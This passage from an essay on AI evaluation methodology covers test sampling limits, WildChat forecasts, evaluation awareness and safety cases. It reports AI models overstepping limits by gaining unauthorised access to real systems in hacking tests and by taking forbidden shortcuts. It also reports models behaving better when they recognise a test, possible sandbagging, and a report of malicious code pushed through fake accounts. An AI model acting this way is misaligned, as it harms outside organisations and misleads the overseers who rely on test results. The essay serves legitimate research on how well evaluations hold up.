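The researchers also used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a behaviour, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) includes more models, and 95% of its WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Calculator hacking appeared in GPT-5.1's replies at a rate similar to the real one, even though no model had the habit when people wrote the prompts.

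This comparison is also the best available evidence on people and uses missing from the data, because WildChat contains almost nothing that people began doing with chatbots after May 2024. About two thirds of the conversations in the sample have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. For ordinary conversation, the forecasts held up surprisingly well over two or three years. For the six behaviours most closely tied to tools and longer tasks, which were uncommon in 2023, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as for the others. If today's conversations are equally uninformative about the uses people invent in the next two years, a forecast could look accurate for familiar uses and still be badly wrong about new ones.

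### What outsiders can check

An outside evaluator can use WildChat to compare models from different companies, which no company can do with private data. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether the replies were misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, a tool from the rival developer Anthropic, and the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. Petri uses a very different method, generating artificial multi-turn conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour, such as deception or resistance to oversight.

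The agreement could mean that ordinary conversations reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high. It could also mean that both methods mostly measure general quality, so a model that follows instructions carelessly does badly on both. Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know which explanation is right. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI model may favour other OpenAI models when it acts as judge. They got almost the same ranking with a different judge, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

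Evaluators outside a company usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which often shows whether a false statement was deliberate. In the paper by Williams and colleagues, the average WildChat error for deceptive and similar behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1 without access to that reasoning, though the difference could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled for replies that concealed the model's uncertainty.

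Outsiders can't confirm the real rates, because only OpenAI has the conversations after release. They have to trust its sampling, its grader and its account of what it left out. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company as independent assessors. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have six weeks from early December to study a handful of models. They may read the models' raw reasoning, some internal evaluations, and many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs. The published terms don't mention users' conversations, which an assessor would need in order to check a forecast against real use.

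Transluce can ask for more access and will report which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its report, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about models for internal use only. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a safety researcher who objects that the assessors' access is too narrow and that none of them can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

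Without revealing any private conversations, OpenAI could publish the share of all replies that each exclusion removes, just as the retinal card lists the share of the district's register that no one tested. Readers could then work out how far the overall rate might be from the forecast if the model behaved worse for the people left out.

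## What tests can show about situations nobody has tried

If OpenAI published the share of replies that each exclusion removes, readers would know how much of today's use its forecasts miss, but they would still know nothing about uses that begin after a model's release. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem as an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice.

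Benchmarks give limited evidence about how a model will behave in situations nobody has tried, for three reasons. Many don't measure the ability they are meant to, since a model can often find the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. Benchmark scores are also weak evidence of how a model behaves with real users. In one study, models fine-tuned to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as before on benchmarks. Finally, developers can't foresee every kind of failure. For example, some models that refused a harmful request would answer it if the user rephrased it in the past tense.

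### The five answers applied to frontier models

Each of the five answers from medicine has a counterpart for frontier models.

| In medicine | For frontier models | What carries over | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| External validation | Testing by outside organisations | The testers have less at stake than the developer | They bring new tasks but seldom new users |
| Local validation | Testing in each product | Results apply to the setting where people will use the model | Users may bring new tasks the day after the test |
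| Label-free estimates | Forecasts from past conversations | The method works where old and new cases overlap | It gives no forecast for new kinds of use |
| Model cards and restricted use | System cards with stated limits | Readers can see what the developer tested | Untested uses are usually allowed |
| Release under monitoring | Staged release with monitoring | Some failures appear only in use | One failure may do great damage before anyone sees it |

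Outside testers of frontier models depend on the developer much more than a hospital does when it validates someone else's model on its own patients. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates such models, had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days. It ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on background knowledge and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview.

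The closest parallel is testing a model in each product built on it. Companies turn one model into many products by adding scaffolds, software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that answers from the bare model are a poor guide to what the finished product will do. A safety questionnaire might tell a model in a few sentences that a new version will replace it tomorrow, and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent at work would have to piece this together from emails and chat messages, some of them irrelevant, and it could actually make the copy. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young admit that the evidence for a difference is preliminary, but it is still a good reason for a hospital to test the product it will use.

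The parallel is weakest for stated limits. The American authorisation of the retinal system IDx-DR covered only adults with diabetes and one model of camera. By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Fable 5.1 as a model for general use, with safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. People may use it for anything the safeguards don't block. A developer could hardly limit a general-purpose model to the tasks it had tested, because people buy it for its generality. The list of dangers to block may also be incomplete. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

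Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Restricting access limits misuse, but vetted users are not a representative sample of the public, so their experience is weak evidence of what everyone else would do with the model.

### How much a clean result is worth

Outside tests often find nothing wrong. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research, and confirmed no cases. AISI is a British government body that tests such models. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result should change anyone's mind.

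Suppose a model gives harmful replies to either 0.1% or 0.05% of prompts, and a tester wants to know which. The tester runs 520 prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark called AdvBench, and sees no harm. At the higher rate, the chance of this result is 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59.4%. At the lower rate, it is 0.9995⁵²⁰, or 77.1%. The likelihood ratio is 59.4/77.1 = 0.77, where a ratio of 1 would be no evidence either way. A tester who began with even odds should now put the chance of the higher rate at 44%.

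In general, if the higher rate is p and the lower one is half of p, a clean result on n prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ ≈ e^(−np/2)

Kaur defines a result's evidential ceiling as the most it can shift belief within a given testing budget. The table shows how many clean prompts a tester needs.

| Higher harm rate | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
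|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

If a tester can run at most 100,000 prompts, finding no failures can halve the odds only for failure rates above about 1.4 per 100,000. Extremist content appeared in GPT-5.2's replies at a rate of about 0.8 per 100,000, which was already below that threshold.

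The same arithmetic is encouraging for common harms. A clean result on 520 prompts cuts the odds that the failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5% almost fourteenfold. Kaur adds that this evidence is 1.4 times as strong as that from a single observed failure. A single failure also favours the lower rate, because a tester would expect about five failures at 1% and two or three at 0.5%.

These figures assume the trials are independent. But benchmarks often contain groups of similar prompts, and a model that handles one prompt in a group will probably handle the rest. With groups of m prompts and a correlation of ρ within each group, n prompts are equivalent to roughly n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274.

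The figures also apply only if the prompts come from the situations of interest. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and a similar benchmark to 9,089 questions from real chatbot users, and found the benchmark prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the users' questions. The benchmark prompts may be more like real attackers' requests, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of such requests.

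### A kind of situation with no trials

Suppose a model has passed every test as a chatbot, and a hospital wants it to manage drug orders, which nobody has tested it on. Suppose also that its harm rate in that job is either 1% or 0.5%. The chance of passing the chat tests depends only on the harm rate in chat. If that rate is unrelated to the drug-ordering rate, the model is equally likely to pass whether its drug-ordering rate is 1% or 0.5%. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so passing gives no evidence about which rate is true, however many chat prompts the tester runs.

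The chat results are evidence about drug ordering only if someone can argue that the two situations are alike. Let c be the probability that the model has the same harm rate in both, with the rates unrelated otherwise. If the rates are the same, a long enough clean chat test makes the higher rate very unlikely in drug ordering too. If they are unrelated, the test gives no information about drug ordering. The test can therefore lower the probability of the higher rate in drug ordering from 50% to (1 − c)/2, but no further. That limit is 25% if c is 50%, and 5% if c is 90%.

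Another million chat prompts would not change that limit, but evidence about c would. Kaur calls the missing step a linking assumption. A clinic would need a similar assumption to apply adults' results to children when the source data include no children.

### A model can recognise a test

Nurses may take more careful photographs during a study, but an X-ray doesn't change because someone is studying it. A language model's reply, however, may change because the model is being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, being tested. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will understate the harm it does in use.

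AI models now commonly recognize that they are being tested. OpenAI found that during part of o3's training, the share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although that part of the training included no alignment tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of runs, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

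A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, which examined the model's internal activity as well as its words. The audit linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic didn't report whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much.

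There is some direct evidence that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into taking a forbidden shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line announcing a test of its behaviour. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results tentative, and they come from one environment. For larger tests, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

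Repeating a test doesn't show how a model behaves outside it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that schemes in 5% of test runs, below a safety limit of 10%. If recognising the test suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%, and more runs would only measure the 5% more precisely. Averaging over test-like and ordinary settings can also hide the difference. A model that misbehaves half the time in both settings has the same average as one that never misbehaves in tests and always does in use.

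A failure in a test still shows that the model can fail in that way, but a low failure rate doesn't show that failures will be rare in use unless the tester has some reason to think the model behaves the same in both. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model too often mentioned being tested.

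Testers can make tests harder to recognise by replaying real conversations, as OpenAI does in deployment simulation. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition in 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. But testers have no real conversations to replay for a situation that hasn't happened yet. Test recognition is also hard to measure. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that models' rankings could change depending on which model had written the examples of ordinary use.

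### A future situation can't be visited

A health district with no data on village patients can send a nurse with a camera to collect some, but nobody can yet sample the tasks that people will give a model next year or the tools it will have by then.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests of hacking ability in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. No sampling plan would have included this situation, because the people running the tests didn't know they had created it. It also reverses the usual worry about evaluation awareness, because the instructions gave the models good reason to treat a real situation as a test.

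Developers can simulate some future situations, for example by building an imitation company network with tools that aren't yet on sale. But they have to invent the details, and have no real cases to compare them with. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that some tasks exist only as tests, so nobody can measure how differently a model would behave on them in real use.

### When one failure outweighs the average

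A screening system harms patients one at a time, so multiplying its error rate by the number of patients gives a fair summary of the harm. But an agent that can act on computer networks might do more damage in a single run than in all its other runs combined.

An average over many runs can also hide a much higher rate of harm in the few runs where serious harm was possible. After the hacking incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, so the four incidents amounted to about one in 120 million. An earlier search covered only the 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests in which Anthropic thought internet access was possible. It found three of the four incidents, or about one in 47,000. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a separate AISI test of Claude Mythos 5, where internet access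 was deliberate, nine of 43 runs included unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. These figures cover different models, tasks and degrees of harm, but the first is so low largely because most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model no chance to do such damage.

Medicine has rare disasters too, and Kaur mentions thalidomide, whose dangers early trials missed. Kaur also shows how a regulator could allow for severity. If releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds that the model is dangerous start even, a clean result has to cut those odds a hundredfold. This takes 915 prompts for a harm rate of 1% and 92,097 for a rate of 0.01%. If the disaster were another 100 times worse, those numbers would only double, because they grow with the logarithm of its severity. Rarity is the greater obstacle to testing, because a harm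 that is 100 times rarer takes about 100 times as many prompts.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on a sample

Developers and safety researchers propose several kinds of evidence for cases where sampling can't work. One is red-teaming, a deliberate search for failures. Suppose a red team would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were (0.1/0.9). By Kaur's calculation, a benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the same team would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would cut the odds by only a third.

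Those success rates are invented, and real ones are hard to get. Testers can try the attack on a model that is known to have the flaw, but the flaw may be harder to find in the model under test, particularly if that model detects that it is being tested. Attackers also search only where they think to look. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risks doesn't mean the risk is low, especially when the red team has limited time or access.

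Evidence about a model's internal mechanisms could in principle cover situations nobody has tried. If researchers could identify the part of a network that produces deception and show that it was missing, they would learn something about every situation at once. Current methods are far from this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to tell test prompts from real ones. Their AUC was above 0.7 for all six models studied, which is better than guessing but may be far from perfect. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think our understanding of models' internals is not yet good enough for a rigorous safety assessment. A deeper problem is that researchers calibrate these classifiers on known examples, so the classifiers may fail in a situation nobody has tried.

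A third approach is to argue that the model lacks the ability to do serious harm, whatever it might be inclined to do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 makes this argument about novel biological and chemical weapons, citing several weaknesses that, in Anthropic's judgement, keep the model from replacing the rare experts such work requires. Such an argument covers untried situations better than any sample could, but it stops holding as models improve. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities, so it had to use other evidence to conclude that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. A model might also do badly on tests on purpose, or do much better once someone gives it better tools.

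Safety cases combine these kinds of evidence. As Bengio and colleagues use the term, a safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for thinking a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) takes this form. Its main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe, hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour in general is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most other kinds of misalignment. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

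Combining several pieces of evidence risks counting the same evidence more than once. Anthropic bases its overall rating of "very unlikely" on four claims, two of which rate hidden misalignment as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is reasonable only if they could fail separately. Suppose a safe model would always pass three tests and a dangerous one would have a 10% chance of passing each. If the tests are independent, passing all three cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of 1,000. But if there is a 5% chance that a dangerous model would recognise all three tests and so behave well, the odds fall only by a factor of about 20, and adding more tests that the model would also recognise can't lower them much further.

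Independent reviewers could look for such shared weaknesses. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did so for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from Anthropic's own report. The company could also have vetoed or redacted their review, though it removed nothing. The hacking incidents have already weakened one such argument, and Anthropic afterwards raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

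### The case for broad testing

Some researchers think this pessimism goes too far. The same network produces a model's replies in every situation, so a tendency that causes harm in a new situation should often show up to some degree in old ones. If a model behaves well across thousands of varied tasks, it is reasonable to raise c for the next task. The COVID-19 models trained on X-rays from 25 British hospital centres did about as well in Leeds. Two very different tests of misbehaviour ranked 11 frontier models in almost the same order. Kaur agrees with many criticisms of benchmarks but rejects the idea that they are close to worthless, and thinks developers should state which claims their tests can support.

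The argument works best for common failures in situations that resemble the tested ones. It is also hard for the people who write a test to judge how varied it is. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. A long and varied benchmark written by Americans could easily have missed this gap.

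Developers can check how far their results carry over by holding out whole kinds of situation, much as statisticians leave out one hospital at a time. They would predict a model's failure rate in the held-out kind from its results in all the others, then run the test. Kaur asks for a similar comparison between known families of attack and families that the developers held back. If the predictions were accurate for many different held-out kinds, developers would have evidence for a high value of c instead of just an opinion. The closest work so far is by Sheahan and Carroll, who used conversations from 2023 and 2024 to forecast the behaviour of much newer models. Their forecasts were much less accurate for newer kinds of use than for ordinary conversation.
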